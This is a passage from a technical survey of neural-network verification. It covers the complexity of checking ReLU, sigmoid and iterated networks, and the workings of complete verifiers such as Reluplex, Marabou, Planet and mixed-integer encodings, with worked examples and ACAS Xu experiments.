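Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, and vⱼ = ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃), where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the values of the literals in clause j. The query is whether y can equal n/2. Every absolute value is at most ½ and no vⱼ is negative, so y reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. For the four-variable formula used earlier, n/2 is 2, and the satisfying input (0, 1, 0, 1) gives y = 2. The input (1, 0, 1, 0) violates one clause and gives y = 1, and the all-½ input gives y = 0.

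Sälzer and Lange show that the hardness does not depend on the particular weights −1, 0, ½ and 1. The problem stays NP-hard when every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, for any positive rational numbers c and d, although their networks then have eight layers. Restricting the weights to −1, 0 and 1 therefore does not avoid the hardness. If the query may use arbitrary linear inequalities, not only those in a single variable, the two values −c and c are enough to make the problem NP-hard.

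### Few inputs

The 3SAT reduction uses one input for each Boolean variable, but many networks that control machines have few inputs. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified have five. With so few inputs, most activation patterns never occur.

To see why, consider the first hidden layer. A neuron there switches between active and inactive along a hyperplane, the set of inputs where its weighted sum is zero. With two inputs this is a line. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes divide the space into at most

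C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. Ten lines in the plane make at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions, whereas ten ReLUs have 1,024 patterns. In the two-input network from the first section, the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0 make 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions, one for each pattern, so nothing is gained there.

Within one region, every first-layer neuron has a fixed phase, so the first layer computes a linear function plus a constant. The second-layer neurons therefore also switch along hyperplanes inside the region. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in an algorithm that starts with the whole input space as one region. For each hidden layer, the algorithm cuts every region along the hyperplanes where that layer's neurons switch and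 discards the pieces that have no interior. It then answers the query by solving a linear program in each final region.

| Inputs | Hidden layers of ten ReLUs | Activation patterns | Regions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 1,024 | 56 |
| 5 | 1 | 1,024 | 638 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 2 | 1,048,576 | 3,136 |

For ℓ layers, counting the output layer, with at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the running time is about n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the length of the query. The aircraft networks have six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Fifty hyperplanes in five dimensions make at most 2,369,936 regions, so six layers allow at most about 2 × 10³⁸ regions. That is far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ activation patterns but still far too many to enumerate, although a given network may have many fewer regions.

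Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, had already used regions to prove that networks with one hidden layer can be verified in polynomial time when the number of inputs is fixed. They proved the same for *two-level lattice networks*, which compute the maximum of several minima of linear functions (each plus a constant). For these networks, the regions are bounded by the hyperplanes where two of the functions are equal. A lattice network can represent any function that a ReLU network computes, but some deep networks have exponentially many linear pieces, and the equivalent lattice network would be exponentially larger. The result therefore does not make deep networks easy to verify.

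### Why the number of inputs stays in the exponent

For any fixed d, the time n^((ℓ−1)d) is polynomial in n, but the polynomial gets worse quickly. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, going from two inputs to five raises it from 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n, and three notions from complexity theory help to decide whether one can exist:

- A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) times a polynomial whose exponent does not depend on d, however fast f grows.
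- The *W-hierarchy* is a sequence of classes W[1], W[2] and so on, whose hardest problems are widely believed not to be fixed-parameter tractable.
- The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is the assumption that 3SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n, so that no algorithm has an exponent growing more slowly than n.

Verification is fixed-parameter tractable in the number k of ReLUs, with f(k) = 2ᵏ. Froese and colleagues prove that the number d of inputs is a less helpful parameter. Deciding *positivity*, whether a network with one output is positive on some input, is W[ℓ−1]-hard in d for ℓ layers, so one hidden layer (ℓ = 2) is enough for hardness. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the exponent in any algorithm's running time must grow at least in proportion to d. With a single input, the problem is still NP-hard if the number of layers may grow,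 and the number of layers must also appear in the exponent. Enumerating regions is therefore essentially optimal in the worst case.

The proof has to fit a hard problem into very few inputs. It starts from a graph whose nodes have k colours and asks for one node of each colour such that all the chosen nodes are connected to each other. The network has only k inputs, one per colour, and the value of each input picks out a node. Suppose there are two colours, the red nodes have the numbers 1 and 2, the blue nodes have the numbers 4 and 8, and the only edge joins 1 and 8. The possible sums of a red and a blue number are 5, 9, 6 and 10. They all differ, so the sum x₁ + x₂ identifies the pair. The network adds up narrow spikes, each made from three ReLUs and reaching a height of 1:

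- spikes in x₁ at 1 and 2, for the red nodes
- spikes in x₂ at 4 and 8, for the blue nodes
- a spike in x₁ + x₂ at 9, for the edge

The input (1, 8) gives 3, while (1, 4) gives only 2 because no edge has the sum 5. In general, the maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains the required nodes, and at least 1 lower otherwise.

Froese and colleagues prove that approximating the maximum output within any factor is also NP-hard. Deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is hard even when all biases are zero. Such a network outputs 0 at the origin, and multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. On a box around the origin, its maximum is therefore 0 if its output is never positive, and greater than 0 otherwise. An approximation within any fixed factor would have to be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so computing it would settle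 whether the output is ever positive. A fast verifier can still compute an upper bound on the output, but if P ≠ NP, it cannot guarantee for every network that the bound is within some fixed factor of the true maximum.

Another possible shortcut is to compute the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. A small constant would prove robustness around many inputs at once. Computing it is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard with two. Froese and colleagues find an exception in *input convex networks*, whose weights are restricted so that the output is a convex function of the input. For these networks, the constant can be computed in polynomial time when changes are measured in Manhattan distance.

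All these lower bounds come from networks built to encode graphs or formulas. The bounds limit what an algorithm can guarantee for every network with few inputs, but they do not establish how many regions a trained network has.

### Narrow networks

The *width* of a network is the number of neurons in each hidden layer. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), Bournez, Cohen and colleagues study networks with a single input between 0 and 1, a fixed small width and any number of layers. Verifying these networks takes polynomial time at width 1 and is NP-complete at width 4. The complexity at widths 2 and 3 is an open question.

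Networks of width 1 are easy to verify because each layer only scales, shifts and clips a single number. The function never switches between increasing and decreasing, and each layer adds at most one bend. A network with L hidden layers therefore has at most L + 1 linear pieces, which a verifier can check one by one.

With two neurons per layer the number of pieces can double each time. The function

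2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying it to its own output gives two such peaks, then four, and ten layers produce 1,024 pieces. Checking every piece is then too slow, but this does not prove that the problem is hard, since a cleverer algorithm might not need to look at every piece.

To prove hardness at width 4, Bournez and colleagues encode a whole truth assignment as one base-4 number, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Binary would not work because reading the first binary digit requires a jump from 0 to 1 at x = ½, and ReLU networks compute only continuous functions. In the base-4 code, numbers that begin with 1 lie below ½ and numbers that begin with 3 lie at ¾ or above, so the network can change its value gradually in the gap between them. The network reads the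 digits and tests the clauses layer by layer, so a longer formula needs more layers but no more width.

Only 2ⁿ numbers between 0 and 1 encode an assignment of n variables. For two variables, these are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. The 3SAT reduction also had to exclude an invalid value, ½, but it had a separate Boolean gadget for each input. Bournez and colleagues instead build a network of width 2 that, applied n times, outputs zero only when the input is very close to a valid number. One neuron in each later layer carries this error value to the output. The later layers can magnify small deviations exponentially, so the gadget has to keep invalid inputs recognisable without weights too long to write down. If the query could restrict the input to valid numbers, width 3 would be enough for NP-completeness.

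Assuming only that P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm exists at width 4, so a network's narrowness alone does not guarantee that a tool will answer quickly. The proof concerns specially constructed networks, and Bournez and colleagues do not offer their results as a practical method for large models.

### Networks applied repeatedly

A network that steers a vehicle influences its own next input, so a safety question may involve many applications of the same network. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, analyse a simple version of this situation. A fixed network of width 4 maps four numbers between 0 and 1 to four numbers in the same range, and its output becomes its next input. The question is whether some starting point in one box reaches another box within T steps. The answer's difficulty depends on how the query states the limit T:

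| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| T written as a row of T marks | NP-complete |
| T written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| no limit | undecidable |

When T is written as a row of marks, the query is at least as long as T, so the network runs for no more steps than the length of the query. In binary, T can be exponentially larger than the query. For example, 20 digits are enough to write one million. **NEXP** is the counterpart of NP in which certificates and checking times may be exponentially long, and it is proven to be strictly larger than NP. The binary version therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP, and the version without a step limit has no algorithm at all.

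The proof makes the network simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The first two numbers store the two halves of the tape in the base-4 code, together with the machine's current state. The third is working space. The fourth starts at 0 and becomes permanently positive if the simulation reads an invalid digit. This check is needed because the network cannot repair invalid inputs. The network computes a continuous function, and any continuous function from a box into the set of valid codes is constant. Since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine will halt, none can decide the reachability question either.

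This argument assumes exact real arithmetic because one real number must hold an unlimited tape. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so the sequence of states must eventually repeat. The network is also a simulator that training a controller would not produce. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm suggest that restricting the network's dynamics or parameters is the remaining way to get tractable cases.

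### Random noise in the weights

If the hard cases of ReLU verification depended on exact coincidences between weights, a little noise would remove them. Noise has a similar effect on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. The method is very slow on some contrived inputs, but after small random changes to any input, its expected running time is polynomial. This result, from *smoothed analysis*, explains why the method is fast in practice.

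As the previous section noted, ReLU verification has no such guarantee. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) lets an adversary choose a network with weights between −1 and 1, then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to every weight and bias before rounding. The noise does not make exact verification easy, even when the network has only one hidden layer and each neuron in it has at most three inputs.

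Noise in the weights could change the answer in an ordinary reduction, because a formula that misses satisfiability by one clause shifts the maximum output by only a fixed amount, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of clauses. Soltanalian therefore starts from Johan Håstad's stronger theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true together from formulas in which at most nine tenths can. Soltanalian then turns a formula with m clauses into a network whose maximum output is exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

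With 600 clauses, the maximum is 200 for a satisfiable formula and at most 180 for the other kind. The query's threshold is 190, which leaves a margin of 10 on either side. Soltanalian's bounds limit the average shift in output caused by the noise to about 5.4. Both the margin and this shift grow in proportion to the number of clauses, m. The probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 10⁻³² for 600 clauses. A verifier with polynomial expected running time on noisy networks would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

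The assumption that no such randomised algorithm exists is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not claim typical trained networks are hard. An adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, whereas training does not choose weights to make the problem hard. The result rules out one reason real networks might be easier, that their weights lack exact coincidences, but other features of trained networks could still make them easier.

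### Sigmoid, tanh and Tarski's problem

Every network so far has been piecewise linear, which is why LRA can express it. Two common smooth activation functions are

σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1)  and  tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid σ takes values between 0 and 1, and tanh takes values between −1 and 1. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, consider queries about networks that use both of them along with ReLU and a logarithmic version of ReLU,

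NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1)

They prove that such queries can express logarithms, exponentials and multiplication, even though the formulas around the network contain only linear constraints.

Logarithms come first. For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is simply ln x. For x between 0 and 1, the construction uses inverse functions. A formula can define the inverse of σ at x by asking for a number a with σ(a) = x, although no network needs to compute it. The three ingredients are

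σ⁻¹(x) = ln x − ln(1 − x)

2·tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)

NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x)

Subtracting the second from the first and adding the third leaves ln x. At x = 0.5, this gives 0 − 1.0986 + 0.4055 = −0.6931, which is ln 0.5 to four decimal places.

The logarithm also gives the exponential, because y = eˣ means the same as x = ln y. It gives multiplication of positive numbers too, because c = a·b exactly when ln a + ln b = ln c. A case distinction covers zero and negative numbers. Conversely, formulas with multiplication and exponentials can describe all four activation functions. For example, y = σ(x) becomes y·(eˣ + 1) = eˣ.

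Verification for these networks is therefore closely tied to *Tarski's exponential function problem*. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every sentence about real numbers with addition, multiplication and comparison. The problem, which dates from the 1950s, is whether this remains true when sentences may also use the exponential function. Isac and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide their verification queries if and only if one can decide all sentences of this extended kind.

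The argument above still has a gap, because a verification query contains only "there exists", while Tarski's problem allows any mixture of quantifiers. Isac and colleagues close it with a theorem by Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie about the function e^(1/(1+x²)). When this function replaces the full exponential, an algorithm can turn every formula into an equivalent one that uses only "there exists". Deciding those formulas would be enough to decide the sentences with the full exponential.

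Tarski's problem appears to be still open in late 2026. Bollig listed its status as unknown in April 2026, and in November Bournez, Cohen and Wurm described exact verification with smooth activations as resting on contested hypotheses. The best-known of these is Schanuel's conjecture, which concerns algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that if the conjecture is true, the answer to Tarski's question is yes. The problem therefore differs from unlimited iteration, for which a proof rules out any algorithm.

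The equivalence also depends on NLReLU, which few networks use. Without it, a positive answer to Tarski's question would still make verification decidable for sigmoid and tanh networks, but no one has proved that a negative answer would make it undecidable. Isac and colleagues cite one unconditional result, in which Ivanov and others showed that verification is decidable for sigmoidal networks with a single hidden layer.

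### What a small tolerance restores

Smooth functions are hard to handle partly because a query must be satisfied exactly. The only solution of σ(x) = 0.75 is x = ln 3 ≈ 1.0986, which is irrational, whereas a satisfiable LRA formula always has a rational solution that a solver can write down. If σ(x) only needs to be within 0.001 of 0.75, x = 1.1 works, since σ(1.1) ≈ 0.7503.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm make this precise with a tolerance δ. The algorithm must return "yes" if some permitted input brings the output within δ of the forbidden region, and "no" if every permitted input keeps it more than 2δ away. Between these cases it may return either answer. Under this definition, verification is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models) and many other functions, even at width 6. A certificate now needs only a limited number of digits, because the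 activation functions' bounded slopes limit how much rounding errors can grow.

With tolerance, a "no" answer still proves the property, because any input that reached the forbidden region would have forced a "yes". A "yes" answer means only that some input brings the output within 2δ of the forbidden region, which may not be a real violation. The verifier therefore remains sound but is incomplete in borderline cases. Tolerance guarantees that an algorithm exists, but not that it is fast, because the problem remains NP-complete.

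Isac and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They convert any quantifier-free linear property into extra neurons, so that the query only asks whether a single output can be at least 0. For the condition "u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0", the new output is

−ReLU(−u) − ReLU(−v)

which is 0 if both conditions hold and negative otherwise. A query can then allow an error by accepting any output above −δ. According to an earlier result that they cite, this tolerant question is NP-complete for activation functions with bounded slope. The tolerance applies only to the final output, however. Isac and colleagues note that a more intuitive definition would allow a small error at every neuron, and they leave the relation between the two definitions open.

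### Weights as unknowns

Queries also involve multiplication when the weights are unknown. Verification is then ∃ℝ-complete even for networks whose only activation function is the identity, by Wurm's theorem from the previous section. The proof shows how such a network can express a polynomial equation.

Wurm's reduction starts from systems whose variables lie between ½ and 2 and whose constraints all have the form a + b = c or a·b = 1. Deciding whether such a system has a solution is already ∃ℝ-complete. The network's single input is fixed at 1, and each variable becomes an uncertain weight on a connection from this input to a neuron, so that the neuron takes the variable's value. The sums become linear constraints on the outputs. For each constraint a·b = 1, Wurm adds an uncertain weight q and uses it on two connections, one from the neuron that holds a and one from the input. These connections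 produce q·a and q·1. Requiring the first to equal 1 and the second to equal b gives q = b and therefore a·b = 1.

For example, the constraints a·b = 1 and a + a = b together require 2a² = 1. The only solution in the permitted range is a = 1/√2 and b = √2, so the forbidden output occurs only at irrational weights. No certificate can therefore list the weights as fractions, even though every number in the query is rational and every neuron is linear.

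Soltanalian's noisy networks do not have this problem because their weights are drawn at random before the verifier starts, so the query contains only known constants and remains in NP. In Wurm's setting, the verifier must consider every combination of permitted inputs and weights within the given intervals. This corresponds to analogue hardware, in which every stored weight is slightly inaccurate. It does not cover a fault in just one weight, and the complexity of that case is still open.

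Verification with unknown weights is decidable, since Tarski's algorithm handles polynomial equations and inequalities. But a tool for ordinary queries cannot treat the weights as extra variables, because its linear constraints would then contain products of two unknowns. Wurm points out that the problem has no polynomial-size translation into a mixed-integer linear program unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

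## Complete verification by case splitting with simplex, SMT and integer programming

The simplest complete verifier solves one linear program for each of the 2ᵏ activation patterns of a network with k ReLUs, stopping when it finds a counterexample or has ruled out every pattern.

Choosing the phases one at a time already saves work, because a contradiction can appear before all of them are chosen. For the query y ≥ 2.5 on the two-input network, if the first neuron is inactive, then a₁ = 0 and y = a₂ ≤ 2, so the query fails in either phase of the second neuron. In a network with 300 ReLUs, a contradiction among ten chosen phases rules out all 2²⁹⁰ patterns that contain them. The running time of a complete verifier therefore depends largely on how early contradictions appear and how much work it takes to find each one.

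### Reluplex: repair first, split later

The simplex method starts with values that satisfy all the equations of a linear program, although some may lie outside their variables' bounds, and repairs them step by step. Some variables, the *basic* ones, are written in terms of the others. The method can change a non-basic variable directly and then recompute the basic ones. If a basic variable is out of bounds, the method swaps it with a non-basic variable that can still move in the needed direction, a step called a *pivot*, and brings the out-of-bounds variable back within its bounds. If no non-basic variable can move that way, the linear program has no solution.

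Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, extends this idea to ReLUs. It treats a ReLU's input z and output a as separate variables that may temporarily violate a = max(0, z). To repair a pair, it either sets a to max(0, z) or sets z to a. It splits the query into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 only after it has repaired the same pair a set number of times, five in their experiments.

On the two-input network, the equations are z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = a₁ + a₂. For the query y ≥ 1.5, with every variable starting at 0, one possible run is:

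| Step | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | a₁ | z₂ | a₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1.5 |
| Raise y to 1.5; a₁ follows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | a₁ does not match z₁ |
| Raise z₁ to 1.5; x₁ and z₂ follow | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x₁ is above 1; a₂ does not match z₂ |
| Lower x₁ to 1; x₂ and z₂ follow | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | a₂ does not match z₂ |
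| Raise a₂ to 0.5; a₁ follows | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | a₁ does not match z₁ |
| Raise a₁ to 1.5; y follows | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | nothing |

The input (1, 0.5) is a genuine counterexample with output 2, and Reluplex found it without splitting. In the last step, Reluplex could have lowered z₁ to 1 instead, but that would have moved x₂ to 0 and z₂ to 1, breaking the second pair again. Because repairs can undo one another, Reluplex needs the limit on repairs to guarantee that it terminates.

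For y ≥ 2.5 no sequence of repairs can succeed, so Reluplex has to rely on the tighter bounds it derives from its equations as it runs. Both z₁ and z₂ are at most 2, so a₁ and a₂ are too. The equation a₁ = y − a₂ then gives a₁ ≥ 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the first neuron is active, because a ReLU with a positive output must be. The same argument shows that the second neuron is active. Then y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. This proof needs no split either, because the bounds derived from y ≥ 2.5 fix both phases.

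On larger networks, splitting and bound tightening work together. Katz and colleagues often observed that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, bound tightening fixed all the others. Bounds also help Reluplex backtrack. If it reaches a contradiction after eight nested splits, and the contradiction depends only on the first five, it can undo the last three at once.

### The ACAS Xu experiments

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 MB. Each network scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn left or right.

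| Property | Networks | Result | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: the "clear" score stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 109.6 for the 41 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
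| 5. Intruder near, from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 27.7 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

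The violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

In the runs that finished, the deepest nesting of splits averaged between 21 and 69, depending on the property, although each network has 300 ReLUs. The proofs of property 1 took about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns of a single network. The size of the input region also made a large difference. Properties 3 and 4 restrict the intruder to a narrow range of distances and angles, and took about 11 and 5 minutes per network, respectively. Property 7, which timed out, allows every direction and almost every distance.

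Tests of local robustness showed the same effect more directly. Katz and colleagues tried five tolerances around each of five inputs to one network. Around one input, a proof took 6 seconds at tolerance 0.01 but 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at tolerance 0.1. They also tested global robustness, which they checked by comparing two copies of the network on every pair of nearby inputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region, and the method worked only on small networks.

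The comparison with general-purpose solvers used eight simple queries on two of the networks, with a limit of four hours each:

| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4, Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, was quick whenever it could avoid case splits and timed out whenever it could not. The comparison has three limitations. All eight queries have solutions, so it did not test how well the solvers prove properties. The four other solvers used exact fractions, which are slower than the floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex. The encoding for Gurobi used one very large constant where it could have used bounds for each neuron, a weakness that matters a great deal in integer programming.

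### From Reluplex to Marabou

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes version 2.0, by which time DeepSoI had replaced Reluplex as the default search procedure. DeepSoI still splits on ReLUs, but between splits it minimises a single measure of how badly the current values violate the ReLU constraints, whereas Reluplex repaired one ReLU at a time.

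If linear constraints guarantee a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, a ReLU with input z and output a is satisfied exactly when a = 0 or a − z = 0. DeepSoI guesses a phase for every neuron, then uses a linear program to minimise the sum of a over the inactive neurons and a − z over the active ones. If the minimum is 0, the solution satisfies every ReLU. Otherwise, DeepSoI changes some of the guesses, partly at random.

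For y ≥ 1.5 on the two-input network, guessing "both active" gives the sum (a₁ − z₁) + (a₂ − z₂) = y − 2x₁. This sum reaches 0 at the input (1, 0), where y = 2, so one linear program finds a counterexample. For y ≥ 2.5, the sum is at least 0.5, because 2x₁ cannot exceed 2. That rules out only the guessed pattern, so DeepSoI is mainly a better way to find solutions. Proofs still depend on splits and good bounds. DeepSoI helps choose the splits by identifying the ReLU with the largest effect on the sum, which Marabou then splits on.

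Other changes reduced the computation each split needs. Marabou introduces a variable s = a − z with s ≥ 0, so that "active" becomes the bound s ≤ 0 and "inactive" becomes a ≤ 0. A split then changes a bound without adding an equation. This more than halved the simplex engine's running time. Marabou also passes bounds through the network's layers at every new search state, a technique from the incomplete verifiers described in the next section.

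Wu and colleagues compared version 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes.

### Letting a SAT solver choose the phases

A *SAT solver* decides whether a Boolean formula is satisfiable. It assigns truth values one by one, works out what they imply and backtracks when a clause fails. A *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver combines a SAT solver with a *theory solver*, here one for linear arithmetic. The SAT solver chooses the phases, and the theory solver checks whether any real numbers fit them. CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat are general SMT solvers, and their results on ACAS Xu show that this combination alone is not enough.

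*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* presents Rüdiger Ehlers's tool Planet, which adapts this design to networks. After the SAT solver has chosen some phases, Planet solves a linear program that encodes those phases exactly and replaces each undecided ReLU with a triangle-shaped relaxation, which the next section explains. If this looser program has no solution, neither does any completion of the partial pattern. Planet then adds a *conflict clause*, a Boolean constraint that prevents the SAT solver from making the same choices again.

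Short clauses are better because they exclude more patterns. Let p₁ and p₂ mean that the first and second neuron are active, and suppose that for y ≥ 2.5 the SAT solver sets p₁ to false and p₂ to true, which makes the linear program infeasible. The obvious clause, p₁ ∨ ¬p₂, excludes only this pattern.

Planet shortens it by *elastic filtering*, which lets each chosen phase be violated by some amount, sᵢ for neuron i, and minimises the total violation. The minimum here is 0.5, with s₁ = 0.5 and s₂ = 0, because the output a₂ can supply only 2 of the required 2.5 and the first neuron, although assumed inactive, must supply the rest. Planet then makes the phase with the largest violation strict again, here by setting s₁ = 0. This makes the program infeasible, so the first neuron's phase is enough to cause the conflict. The new clause is p₁, which excludes both patterns in which the first neuron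 is inactive.

Planet also derives phases without solving a linear program, by passing bounds forwards and backwards through the network. For the query y ≥ 1.5, choosing the inactive phase for the first neuron makes a₁ = 0, so a₂ must be at least 1.5 and the second neuron must be active. This propagation takes time linear in the size of the network and serves the same purpose as deriving implied truth values in a SAT solver.

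Ehlers tested Planet on 500 queries about a small network that predicts collisions between two vehicles. With a plain encoding, Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical. When Ehlers added the linear constraints that Planet computes for its relaxation, Yices improved but remained slower than Planet, while Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries. Much of the specialised solver's advantage therefore came from these constraints, which general solvers can also use. This also makes the earlier ACAS Xu comparison weaker evidence about Gurobi.

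Planet soon reached its limits on images. For a digit classifier with 2²¹⁰ combinations of phases, it took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that changing each pixel not near the border by up to 8% could not turn a particular 3 into a 4. At 12%, it timed out after four hours. The solver was learning long clauses that each excluded only a small part of the search space.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) obtains clauses with less computation. It connects Marabou, as the theory solver, to the SAT solver CaDiCaL. When a linear program is infeasible, the simplex method can supply a combination of equations that contradicts the variable bounds, and PICID checks where those bounds came from. In the two-input example, the equation is a₁ + a₂ − y = 0. If the first neuron is inactive, then a₁ ≤ 0, a₂ ≤ 2 and y ≥ 2.5, so the left side is at most −0.5 and cannot be 0. Of the three bounds, only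 a₁ ≤ 0 depends on a chosen phase, so the clause is again p₁. Elastic filtering had to solve further linear programs to find this clause, whereas PICID derives it from the contradiction it already has. The same contradictions form the basis of proofs that a separate program can check, as a later section explains.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) adds a mechanism to Marabou that reuses learned clauses in related queries. This is safe when the new query only tightens the old one. The clause p₁ learned from y ≥ 2.5 also holds for y ≥ 2.7, but not for y ≥ 1.5, since the input (0.9, −1) makes the first neuron inactive and gives an output of 1.9. Related queries are common, for example when a user searches for the largest tolerance at which a classifier is robust.

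### Mixed-integer programming

Integer programming expresses the two phases of a ReLU with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If l and u are lower and upper bounds on z, with l < 0 < u, the constraints are

a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u·δ

a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

In the two-input network, both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the last two constraints become a ≤ 2δ and a ≤ z + 2(1 − δ). If δ = 1, they become a ≤ 2 and a ≤ z. Together with a ≥ z, this gives a = z, the active phase. If δ = 0, they become a ≤ 0 and a ≤ z + 2. The first forces a = 0 and hence z ≤ 0, and the second adds nothing because z is never below −2. The encoding is therefore exact. Early versions date from 2017, when *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* also reduced reachability to constraints for each layer.

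A solver such as Gurobi starts by letting every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If its largest possible y is below the threshold in the query, the property holds. Otherwise the solver sets one δ to 0 and to 1 in turn and repeats the process. The bounds l and u do not change which solutions the exact encoding has, but they strongly affect the intermediate linear programs. The table gives the largest y at each stage for the correct bounds and for a careless choice of ±100:

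| Phases set so far | Largest y with l = −2, u = 2 | Largest y with l = −100, u = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 101 |
| δ₁ = 0 | 2 | 51 |
| δ₁ = 1 | 3 | 52 |
| δ₁ and δ₂, any values | at most 2 | at most 2 |

With the tight bounds, the solver can discard the case δ₁ = 0 before setting δ₂, because 2 is below 2.5, and it solves five linear programs in total. With the loose bounds, it can't discard anything until it has set both variables, so it solves seven. The difference is small here, but with hundreds of neurons and loose bounds, the solver may have to set almost every δ before it can discard anything. The encoding that Katz and colleagues gave to Gurobi has this weakness because it uses one very large constant. *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* (2020) also reports that tight bounds reduce both the search space and the solving time.

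Tight bounds can also remove a δ. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4, both z₁ and z₂ lie between 0.1 and 1.4. Both neurons are then always active, so the query is a single linear program. This is why checking robustness with a small tolerance can be easy even for a network with many ReLUs.

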